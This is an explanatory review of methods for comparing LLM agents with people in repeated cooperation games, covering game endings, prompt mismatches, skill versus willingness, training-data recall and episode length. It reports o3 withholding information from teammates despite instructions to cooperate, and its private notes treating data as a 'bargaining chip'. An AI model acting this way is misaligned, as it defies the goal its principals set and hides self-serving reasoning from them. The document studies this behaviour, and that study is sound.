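|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 round** | 9.2% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| **2 rounds** | 27.4% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 21.4% |
| **4 rounds** | 37.6% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.0% |

The top row describes the same game in two ways, because a random end with no chance of continuing is a single round. People treated it as one, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions used the random-end wording. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future makes models more cooperative even when no further round can happen.

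But nearly all of this difference came from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time with the random-end wording and 37.5% of the time with the known-end wording, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 62.5% to 25%. The other four models averaged about 9% with either wording.

The games with an expected four rounds show a similar split. The two Claude models cooperated far more with a random end, but GPT-4o cooperated less, in 36.6% of rounds with a random end and 46.9% with a known one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, cooperated in less than 5% of rounds under both conditions. Saying that these models as a group cooperate more when the end is uncertain is therefore misleading.

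The models also didn't cooperate more when the game was more likely to continue. The payoffs were 65 points for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection and 100 for defecting alone, so the cooperation threshold was 35/65, or about 0.54. A 50% chance of continuing is just below that threshold, and a 75% chance is well above it. When the chance rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose by 10 percentage points, but no model's rose by even 1 point, and GPT-4o's fell by almost 12.

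The human and model figures may not be perfectly comparable, because Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs and the models' instructions contained only one. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the results for any one model are rough because there were only four copies of each. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2026 that newer models clearly respond to repetition, but they compared single plays with games that end at random, so their results don't show whether the models distinguish a random end from a known one.

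Teo tested this distinction in a public goods game by changing what the prompt said about the ending. Some Qwen 2.5 agents read that the game would last ten rounds, and others that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. A third version mentioned only "a series of rounds". The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens out of 20 with the random end than with the known one, depending on the sampling temperature. Smaller models and models not trained to follow instructions contributed about the same under both.

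The largest model therefore responded to the type of ending, but apparently not to how close the end was. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few settings, all involving a 3-billion-parameter model told that it was competing, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

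Teo also added a sentence stating that the current round was the last. The largest model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The model did respond to the others' expected contributions, giving about half a token or more for each extra token it was told they would give. People who cooperate conditionally respond to a similar degree. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response associated with a type of game rather than working out what to do in the current round.

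This interpretation fits the results, but the last-round test has a possible flaw. The sample prompt that Teo prints announces ten rounds, lists two past rounds and then states that this is the final round. If the agents received this prompt, they had contradictory information about when the game would end. The ordinary prompt doesn't include the current round number, so an agent has to work it out by counting the past rounds. Losing track of the game could therefore partly explain why agents didn't defect more in the last round.

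More capable models do seem to react to the last round. Teo reports that *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation across Providers and Generations* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that they switched to defection in the last round of a finite game. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than the ones he studied.

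Last-round defection is weak evidence of backward induction. A player only has to notice that nobody can retaliate any more, which makes the last round like a single play, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models rarely cooperate in single plays. Backward induction also requires the player to see that retaliation no longer deters defection in the round before, and so on back through the game. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner until the last round may simply be playing well, so a better test is whether defection begins earlier when the agent faces a partner that it expects to reason the same way.

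### A misread result

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an earlier version of their benchmark. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exchanging messages before each round. According to the original paper, each game lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, and the players knew the maximum. The paper compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts.

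Constant defection was the right prediction to compare against for the game as described, because backward induction needs only a known maximum number of rounds. But the program had run a different game. Every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt included the current round number but nothing about the game's length. Because the models did not know of a last round, the prediction of constant defection did not apply, and their high cooperation did not contradict it.

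The 0.5 threshold can't replace it either, since the agents were not told a continuation probability. Whether a selfish player should cooperate in such a game depends on how long that player expects it to last, which the experiment did not measure. Hiding the length therefore leaves the experimenter without a definite prediction to test.

The correction also changed the apparent trend in cooperation. In the original records, cooperation fell from 89.7% in the first two rounds to 76.0% in rounds 11 to 15. Most of this decline came from empty answers, which the program recorded as defections, rather than from the start of unravelling. The experiment capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and some models used them all on hidden reasoning before giving a decision.

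About 5% of answers were empty in the first two rounds, compared with 15% in rounds 11 to 15. Among the answers that contained text, cooperation fell only from 94.5% to 89.5%. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was affected most and gave no answer in 78% of its rounds. The original paper had described its behavior as "strategic defection timing". Researchers should check that recorded defections were real choices rather than empty answers before interpreting a decline in cooperation as a response to the approaching end of the game.

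### What a report must state about the ending

A report needs to give the actual length of the game, the length that players were told, the rule for continuing and whether players could see the round number, because readers can't tell which theory applies from a phrase such as "a ten-round game". The table gives these details for four conditions discussed above.

| Condition | Actual length | Announced length | Continuation rule | Round number |
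|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teo, known end** | 10 rounds | 10 rounds | Fixed | Not stated, but countable from the list of past rounds |
| **Zheng and colleagues, longest random end** | Varied, 4 rounds expected | No fixed length | 75% chance of another round | Shown |
| **Pechon-Elkins and Chun, prisoner's dilemma** | 15 rounds | None | Fixed, but hidden from players | Shown |
| **Bigoni and colleagues, short random end** | Varied, 20 seconds expected | Average of 20 seconds | 0.8% chance of ending at each 0.16-second tick | Elapsed time shown on a graph |

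If the ending is random, researchers should also report whether the program had a maximum length and whether players knew about it. A single phrase in the instructions can also change the game. In another of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, which involved bluffing, the prompt did reveal the length by showing the round as "Round n of 10". Readers can check such details if the report includes the full instructions for both people and agents.

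## Giving people and agents the same game, and separating skill from willingness

A game with the same payoffs and the same ending can still be quite different for people and agents. A person in a laboratory watches a screen, hurries to beat a time limit, gets tired and takes home money, while an agent reads text and replies without a time limit. Any of these differences could change how much each side cooperates, so the experimenter should either remove it or report it and say which way it probably shifts the result.

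| | Common difference | Which way it could push the result | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | The agent's prompt adds a goal or a personality | Towards whatever the addition favours: "maximise your payoff" favours defection, "help the group" favours cooperation | Give both the same text, then rerun the agent without the addition |
| **View of the game** | People see a screen, the agent reads text | Misreadings can make the agent look selfish, while text that states exact totals can make it look skilled | Have some people play from the agent's text |
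| **Available actions** | The agent picks ready-made moves such as "go to the nearest apple", people steer step by step | The agent looks more skilled | Give both the same list of actions |
| **Time to decide** | People face a time limit, the game waits for the agent | People make more slips, which may look like defection or generosity | Pause the game for both, or vary people's time limit |
| **Memory** | The agent gets an exact record, people rely on recall | The agent finds it easier to reciprocate, and also to hold a grudge | Show people the same record |
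| **Communication** | One side can chat, or can chat for longer | The side that can make agreements cooperates more | Use the same channel and limits |
| **Practice** | People carry lessons from one game to the next, the agent starts afresh | Either way, since people may learn that free-riding pays or that cooperation does | Compare first games only, or put records of practice games in the prompt |
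| **Incentives** | People earn money and tire, the agent only has a stated goal | Generosity costs the agent nothing, so it may cooperate more; tired people play carelessly | Change the payoffs, and compare people's early and late games |

Identical instructions don't help if they describe the game incorrectly. In one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, a storyteller gives a clue and predicts how confident the guesser will be. According to the prompt, both players would earn a point for an accurate prediction, but the program awarded a point only to the storyteller. A guesser who acted on the prompt was pursuing a reward that did not exist. The experimenter can catch this kind of error by playing a few rounds by hand and comparing the scores with the instructions.

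Borrowed human data can create a larger mismatch. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a critique of using LLMs to simulate people, acknowledges this problem in its own comparison. Its human figures come from a public goods game, but its agents harvested a resource that regrows, and they could go bankrupt if they took too little. Regrowth gives even a selfish player a reason to hold back, while the risk of bankruptcy gives even a generous player a reason to take more. Because these two differences have opposite effects, it is hard to say how much restraint people would have shown in the agents' game.

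Unusable replies can also distort the result, as Kimi K2's empty answers did. If Ye and colleagues' program could not read an agent's answer, it repeated the prompt once before entering a defection. The team also recorded whether each reply was valid, so anyone with the data can tell formatting errors from real defections.

Some differences in presentation matter little. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the record of past rounds as either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Most of these changes shifted its cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points, while changing the layout of the agent's description shifted it far more.

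### Paying people and telling agents a goal

Experimenters pay people so that the points matter to them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* copied the points from an earlier human experiment but did not convert them into money, on the grounds that LLMs need no incentive to play. It instead prompted each agent to maximise its payoff over the hundred rounds.

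*Same Method, Different Task* disputes that a stated goal can replace payment. It argues that a small payment motivates people because they have spent their lives competing for resources and looking after their reputations. On this view, a model may have something like interests as an assistant, such as being helpful, but it has none as a simulated fisher, so it loses nothing by giving up ten fish.

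Whether agents had to resist a temptation to defect matters a great deal if they are standing in for people, but not if a company just wants its purchasing agents to avoid a ruinous price war. *Same Method, Different Task* considers the objection that social scientists only need the group's overall pattern to be right, and replies that research on cooperation is about why individuals cooperate. This seems right, because an agent that was never tempted to defect may react quite differently from a person when the temptation grows.

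Experimenters can at least test whether the payoffs affect an agent's choices. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs of 10 for defecting alone, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, then multiplied all four by a constant. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The continuation probability needed for cooperation is 0.5 with either set of payoffs, so an agent that cooperates more with one set is reacting to the size of the numbers.

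A second test would change the relative payoffs. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 9 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125. In a game with a random end, an agent that pursues points should then cooperate at least as much as before. If its cooperation stays the same across a wide range of such changes, it probably isn't pursuing points.

### Unwilling or unable

Even in a perfectly matched game, an agent that harms the group may be unwilling to cooperate, or it may have misread the map, the rules or the history. An agent in the pond game might catch 20 fish when the sustainable catch is 10 because it is trying to get ahead of the others, because it assumes the pond refills however few fish remain, or because it misread the stock as 160. The catch is the same in each case, but an unwilling agent needs a different goal or incentive, while a confused one needs a clearer prompt.

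Incompetence can also look like restraint. An agent that keeps getting lost in a simulated orchard, for example, picks few apples and leaves plenty for everyone else. This risk is greatest in games with a map, such as the harvesting game discussed later, which GPT-4 agents played through a text interface.

One way to separate skill from willingness is to ask the agent questions about the game. Fontana and colleagues tested comprehension of the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a round), the history (such as what a player did in round 5) and the current state (such as a player's total points). They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against a partner that moved at random. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100% of the time.

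These questions also exposed a fault in an earlier prompt. It left out the running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and often got them wrong. Llama 2's answers were nearly perfect once the prompt included the totals. People should see the same totals and answer the same questions, because having to keep count in their heads would create a new mismatch with the agent.

An agent can pass such a quiz and still fail to use the information when it chooses a move. When Llama 2 could see the full record, it went back to cooperating with a partner that always defected. Fontana and colleagues suggested that it may have preferred cooperation for its own sake, which is a matter of willingness, or may have been bad at drawing conclusions from a long prompt, which is a matter of skill. Good quiz scores don't show which explanation is correct.

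A solo version of the task removes the conflict between players. A single fisher who understands the pond takes 40 of the 80 fish each round, which leaves 40 to double back to 80. If the game has an announced end, the fisher takes all 80 in the last round. An agent that empties the pond in round one when playing alone must be misjudging how the fish grow back, because it has nobody to exploit. If an agent manages the pond well alone but overfishes in a group, ignorance of the growth rule can't be the reason.

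The agent might still have misjudged how much the other fishers would take. To test for this, the experimenter could let one agent set all four catches, with the same display as in the group game, and ask it to maximize the total catch. The prisoner's dilemma has no solo version, because every payoff depends on a partner. The nearest equivalent is to tell the agent which rule its partner follows and ask for the plan that earns the most. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, for example, the agent should propose cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

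### Automating part of the job

Another approach is to have the program do one part of the job and see how well the agents do the rest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did this with eight models in a simulated company. Ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds, each prompted to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could ask for pieces and send them to others as often as they liked, and they could submit any task once they had all four pieces for it. Each submitted task earned the agent $10,000 and was replaced by a new one.

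Yadav and colleagues also ran a program that followed an obvious policy: ask for everything missing, send whatever others request and submit finished tasks immediately. Its average of 204 completed tasks served as the ceiling. They then tested each model in three conditions. In the first, the agents did everything themselves. In the second, the program made all the requests, so the group's result depended mainly on whether agents shared. In the third, the program answered every request truthfully, so the result depended on whether agents asked for the right pieces and submitted their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling for five of the models.

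| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program shares information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% when the program did the sharing, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to share, the group reached only 15.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in both conditions, with 90.7% when it had to share and 80.3% when it had to ask and submit. Imperfect execution lowered its results more than failure to help did, though the gap between its two figures is small for an experiment with five runs per condition.

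GPT-5-mini was good at asking and submitting but bad at sharing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the reverse. A researcher could not have seen this from the overall scores. The models scored 38.6% and 30.5% respectively when they did everything themselves, and a researcher might have concluded that they had much the same problem.

A low score in the sharing condition can still reflect more than unwillingness to share. With automatic requests, GPT-5-mini's score fell by half, and the score of o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. Neither score should have fallen if the automatic requests only relieved agents of work. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

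In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, o3 also failed to submit many tasks for which it already had all four pieces. It submitted 42.6% of them when the program made the requests, but 100% when the program did the sharing. The exact rate is uncertain because the paper puts o3's submission rate without automation at 44.6% in one table and 17.2% in another. Even so, some of what looks like withholding must be poor execution that appears only when an agent has to handle requests.

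But o3 did withhold information. It truthfully answered only 61.7% of the automatic requests, and a task earns nothing if any piece is missing. If an agent needed four pieces from others and each request had an independent 61.7% chance of an answer, all four would arrive on the first attempt only 14% of the time.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting. A keyword search found explicit mentions of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause, so they are supporting evidence at best.

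Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece truthfully shared raised o3's output from 34.4 tasks to 100. This suggests o3 had been unwilling to share, since a bonus doesn't teach an agent how. But spelling out the policy of asking, sending and submitting, without a bonus, also raised output, to 62.8 tasks, so o3 may not have fully worked out what the instruction to cooperate required. Most likely, o3 was partly unwilling and partly confused, with unwillingness the larger problem.

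This game is not a social dilemma, because the sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends and so earns the same whether it shares or withholds. A selfish agent would be indifferent. The experiment therefore tests whether agents follow an instruction to help when helping requires no sacrifice. Claude Sonnet 4 might share far less if each piece it sent reduced its own revenue. The pursuit of higher earnings can't explain o3's withholding.

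The method would still work in a social dilemma. In the pond game, the program could calculate the largest catch that lets the pond refill and show it to every agent, so that no agent would overfish because of an arithmetic mistake. In the orchard, the program could move each agent to the apples and let it decide only how many to pick. Experimenters should also run the fully scripted version, as Yadav and colleagues did, to find out what perfect play would achieve.

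### When the agent already knows the game

Researchers have written about the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game for decades, and much of that writing is in models' training data. An agent may therefore recall the expected answer instead of working out what to do. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that a simulation can repeat earlier findings from the model's training data. As their title suggests, the agent's moves may look the same whether it recalls the answer or works it out.

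One study, quoted by its critics, defends its design on the grounds that its options had symmetrical payoffs, so no answer was right in advance and a model had none to recall. This defence doesn't apply to social dilemmas, because cooperating and defecting have different payoffs and any game theory textbook explains which one a selfish player should choose.

Barrie and Törnberg point out that an easy first check is to ask the model whether it recognises the scenario. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) did this on a large scale. In its September 2026 version, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given the instructions from 576 published simulations and asked to infer what each was meant to test. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 77% for games about cooperation, reciprocity and trust, and about 91% for public goods and shared-resource games.

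An earlier pilot with older models, such as GPT-4o, found a rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so a different mix of experiments could explain some of the rise.

An agent can recognise a game without recall determining how it plays. A chess player who recognises an opening may still think about the next move. The recognition test also asked models directly what an experiment was for, a question that may never come up during play. People can also work out what an experiment is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

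It is also unclear whether recall would push an agent toward cooperation or defection. The textbook prediction for a game with a known end is constant defection, but the same literature praises tit-for-tat, and most stories about sharing a resource recommend restraint. *Same Method, Different Task* suggests that the push toward cooperation is stronger. Its agents settled on cooperation in particular, as one would expect of a model trained on text that approves of it. According to the paper, the most plausible alternative explanation is that models tend to repeat one favoured answer whatever the game, but this is also the least tested alternative.

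Researchers can test whether a model is relying on recall by disguising the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* left out the game's name and the story about prisoners, and called the options blue and yellow. But it did not run an undisguised version for comparison, so it does not measure the disguise's effect. A strong model might also recognise the game from its payoffs, so it makes sense to ask again whether the model recognises the game after disguising it.

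Recent tests that did compare wordings found very large changes in some models and almost none in others. In Ye and colleagues' layout test, when two copies of a model played each other, cooperation shifted by about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly as much as for GPT-5.2, and by about 36 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek V3.2 barely reacted. Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round with a table than with plain prose. That is the whole gain from defecting on a cooperator, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

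GPT-5.2 also cooperated more when the instructions used moral language, calling the options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", than when they used standard game-theory terms. People might well respond to such words in the same way, so this result is little help in judging how humanlike the model is unless people play both versions. It is harder to think of a good reason for anyone to change strategy just because a table has replaced a paragraph.

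Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded a game in which players can bluff about a hidden number. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant rounds with the original wording and in 65 to 67% with two plainer versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to 59% with all three. The plainer versions dropped the word "bluff", but they also added the exact range of permitted claims in each round. With ten games for each model and wording, the size of GPT-4o-mini's increase is convincing, but these differences leave its cause uncertain.

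*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a fuller study by Ye and colleagues, reports that play between agents can amplify or dampen the effect of a change in wording, depending on the model and the change. Testing rewordings on one agent at a time is therefore not enough. An experimenter should repeat the whole game under each wording, with the same kinds of partner as in the main experiment.

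These tests show how much an agent depends on wording, but they can miss recall, because an agent that recognises the game under every wording could give the same recalled answer each time. A better test for recall keeps the familiar story and changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can be changed so that both players get 2 points whenever their choices differ. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. Defecting also no longer puts a player ahead of the partner, so an agent that defects in the last round is probably recalling its answer to the original game.

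## Choosing how long an episode lasts

The number of rounds a test needs depends on the behavior it is meant to detect. Some behavior appears within three rounds, and some only after weeks of play. Even a well-matched game can end too early. For example, if the pond game ends after two rounds, the damage is not yet visible.

### What needs time to appear

Retaliation and repair take only a few rounds. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat and its partner defects once, in round three. The agent defects in round four, while the partner returns to cooperating, so the agent cooperates again in round five. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat, it defects in round five in response to the agent's defection, the agent defects in round six, and they keep alternating defections. A few more rounds are enough to distinguish this pattern from a return to mutual cooperation.

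Ten rounds give players time to repair cooperation after an early defection, but not if the first defection comes in round nine. If nobody defects, researchers can't observe how the agent responds to defection, even in a 500-round game. Scripting one early defection takes less compute than adding hundreds of rounds.

A shared resource can take much longer to fail, depending on how fast it regrows. The four fishers can take 40 fish from the pond every round without shrinking it. If they take 44, which is 10% too many, the pond holds 72 fish at the start of round two, 56 in round three and 24 in round four, when they catch the last of them.

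In a lake of 8,000 fish where the fish left after each round increase by only 10%, up to 8,000, a group can safely take 727 fish a round. If it takes 800, again 10% too many, the lake still holds about 6,700 fish after ten rounds, and the group doesn't catch the last of them until round 26. Its total catch stays ahead of that of a group taking 727 until round 28. A ten-round test scored by total catch would therefore rank the overfishing group higher.

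Agents may also behave differently once their prompt contains a long record of past rounds. Testing this requires a long episode, since an agent can't see 80 past rounds before round 81. The program must also show the agent all of those rounds, whereas in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments it showed only the last three. The number of rounds in an episode and the number the agent can see are therefore separate choices.

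Learning across episodes requires more episodes rather than longer ones. An agent also needs a record or notes from earlier games, because without them it starts its four-hundredth game knowing no more than it did at the start of its first.

### What an early collapse shows

If a group empties its pond in round six and the fish can't come back, the pond will still be empty in round 100. A group that collapses irreversibly in a short episode has therefore also failed in any longer run of that episode. Early success doesn't guarantee later success, because a group that is doing well in round ten may collapse in round eleven.

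The same asymmetry applies to collapse rates, because the share of episodes that have collapsed can't fall as the game goes on. If four of ten groups collapse within ten rounds, at least four would have collapsed by round 100 if they had kept playing. The short test therefore gives a minimum for the failure rate, and the rate over 100 rounds could be anything from 40 to 100%.

Comparisons between models can still mislead when episodes are short. If four of model A's ten groups collapse within ten rounds and none of model B's do, B looks better. But B's groups may all be overfishing slowly and collapse by round 26, while A's six surviving groups have found a sustainable catch. The lack of early collapses therefore doesn't show that B's groups are fishing sustainably, even though the early collapses do show a problem with A.

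The asymmetry only covers damage that players cannot undo, and the damage from most defection is reversible. Llama 2, for example, resumed cooperating late in some of Fontana and colleagues' games, so a researcher who stopped at round ten and reported a permanent breakdown would have been wrong.

It also assumes that play up to the collapse would have been the same in a longer game. Fishers who know that round ten is the last have a reason to take everything then. A group that does this may have managed the pond perfectly until then and might have continued to do so for 100 rounds. An experimenter should therefore not count a collapse in the announced last round as evidence about longer games. Players who know the game will last 100 rounds may also play differently from the start.

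A collapse in one episode does not rule out success in the next. People who have emptied one pond may be more careful with the second, and so may agents if they receive a record of what happened. A larger stock, a clearer warning or different partners could also change the outcome. An early collapse is strong evidence about one group under one set of conditions, but the experimenter needs more episodes to find out how common such collapses are.

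The value of a longer run depends on the kind of mistake players make. When fish double each round, any shortfall roughly doubles too, so a small error repeated every round soon has a large effect. In a lake of 8,000 fish that double after each catch, a group can take 4,000 a round forever, but taking 4,001 empties the lake in round twelve. An occasional lapse is much easier to miss than a repeated error.

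In the pond, taking even 41 fish a round instead of 40 causes a collapse in round six, so 12 rounds are enough to expose steady overharvesting. The main benefit of 120 rounds would be to give a usually careful agent ten times as many chances to make a mistake.

### How people's play changed over 400 games

People's play can keep changing for much longer than a laboratory session lasts. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience makes cooperation unravel. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel attributed this largely to differences in payoffs and other conditions. In their own experiment, more than 200 students each played 20 to 30 games with a known end.

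Players tended to settle on a threshold rule, cooperating as long as their partner did up to a chosen round and defecting from then on. With experience, they moved that round earlier. Embrey and colleagues concluded that cooperation would eventually unravel completely, but too slowly to observe in a laboratory.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this prediction by bringing the same people back online for 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day, participants played 20 ten-round games, with a new random partner for each game. Each player earned 5 points a round for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. Of the 113 people who started, 94 completed the experiment, playing an average of 375 games each.

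At first, the results matched the prediction. People cooperated in more than 80% of first rounds on day one but much less often in the last rounds, and over the next few days they began to defect earlier. After about day seven, or roughly 140 games, the round of first defection no longer changed detectably from day to day. Throughout the experiment, 15 to 20% of games contained no defection.

Unravelling stopped because a large minority kept cooperating. Mao and colleagues estimated which rule each person was following in each game. By their estimate, 36 of the 94 people cooperated for as long as their partner did, including in the last round, in at least 80% of their games from day seven on. The other 58 tended to start defecting earlier over time, moving from round ten to round nine, eight or seven.

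The share of games without defection fits this estimate. If 40% of players never defect first and the computer pairs people at random, both players will be this type in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games. Mao and colleagues call these players resilient cooperators. They earned less than the others on every day from the second onward, so they were not simply slow to notice that defecting late paid more.

Short tests can be too pessimistic about cooperation as well as too optimistic. Cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell during a session but partly recovered overnight. In the first game of a day, it was on average 17 percentage points higher in round nine and 14 points higher in round ten than in the last game of the day before. Someone who saw only one session and extended the downward trend would have predicted far more unravelling than took place.

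The result has some limits. The payoffs were relatively favourable to cooperation. Participants knew how long the experiment would last and could have worked out that they would keep meeting the same people, though anonymously. The stable period covered only 14 sessions, or nearly three weeks. Mao and colleagues used a learning model to predict that enough resilient cooperators can stop unravelling permanently, but they did not observe this.

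Any comparison between LLM agents and human players depends heavily on how experienced the humans are. Agents that start every game afresh might look more cooperative than people on day ten but less cooperative than people on day one. Researchers should therefore report how many games the people had already played.

The length of each game also affects how people play it. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more at the start when a game with a known end was longer. Fréchette and Yuksel found that in games with random endings, the length of earlier games affects cooperation too, so a group that happens to get long games early may cooperate more later.

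### How a long record affects language models

Liu and colleagues tested how a long record of past rounds affects seven models. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games together, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and record length three times.

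In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed high however much of the record the agents saw. In the other 18, it was 3 to 85 percentage points lower when agents saw 80 rounds than when they saw two. The table shows the average cooperation rate in five of the combinations. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open models from OpenAI. The trust game is a two-player game in which only one player gains by defecting on a cooperator.

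| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, trust game** | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game** | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, trust game** | 50.8% | 47.0% | 32.8% | 6.9% |

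An agent in a ten-round game sees at most nine past rounds. A ten-round trust game would therefore miss most of the fall in GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation, which came with longer records. Testing this model only on the prisoner's dilemma would not have revealed a problem at any record length.

This experiment varied how many past rounds the agents could see, not how long they played. The length of the games is also unclear. According to the paper's description of the method, each game had a 99% chance of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Games like that would last about 99 rounds on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 would reach round 500. Only 45% would reach round 81, where an agent first sees 80 past rounds.

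But the paper also describes every interaction as 500 rounds long and quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500. It reports more than 378,000 samples of written reasoning, and multiplying seven models, four games, nine record lengths, three runs and 500 rounds gives exactly 378,000. Most likely, every game ran for 500 rounds and the 99% chance appeared only in the prompt.

Playing for a long time may not have destroyed cooperation by itself. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds in a 500-round prisoner's dilemma when it could see only the last two rounds. It cooperated less in the same game when it could see more of the previous rounds.

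These averages don't show how quickly cooperation broke down. The first ten rounds make up 2% of a 500-round game, so GPT-OSS-20B could have cooperated in all of them and still finished at 20.6%. The cooperation rate in each round would show whether a ten-round test would have caught the problem.

A further experiment suggests that past defections in the record, rather than the length of the prompt, reduced cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, but all five models they tested cooperated much more. A long test in which nobody defects may therefore be no more informative than a short one.

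The agents' written reasoning suggests how groups get stuck not contributing. In one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B could see the last 20 rounds and decided in round 48 to contribute only if both other players, which were copies of the same model, contributed first. If all three adopt this rule, nobody contributes again. An agent that sees only the last two rounds can't see older defections, so it has less reason to withhold its contribution.

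Whether models write out their reasoning also affects cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned before choosing and in 100% when it gave only its choice. An experimenter who switches off reasoning in a pilot study to save money could therefore choose the wrong length. All seven models are open and were released by 2025, so current models may respond differently to long records.

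#### Agents that look only one round ahead

Adding rounds may have no effect on an agent that treats each round as a separate game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering. In round three of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, the model calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round, however likely the partner is to cooperate, and it defected. The calculation was correct but left out the 27 rounds still to come.

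Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding Qwen3-8B that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They paired the model with generous scripted partners, which help sustain cooperation, and with extortionate ones, which try to exploit their opponent. The model's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones without the reminder, and 80 points higher with it.

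The game was the same length as before, so the model could already tell partners apart but had not been planning far enough ahead to make full use of this. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. It did not help a model that answers without reasoning first. Jung and colleagues call the added sentence "long-horizon framing", which is different from a long episode.

They also ran a small version of Mao and colleagues' experiment. In each episode, every pair among five agents played a ten-round game, and the agents saw anonymous totals of earlier choices to cooperate or defect. In some groups, they prompted two of the five agents to be resilient cooperators. The other three cooperated more than agents in groups without resilient cooperators when the models were ones that reason before answering, but less with the other models.

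Because the cooperators were following instructions, the experiment does not show whether any model would resist unravelling on its own. Some agents also defected early or switched back and forth, rather than following the human pattern of cooperating first and defecting near the end. The round of first defection, which worked well as a measure for people, can therefore leave out much of what agents do.

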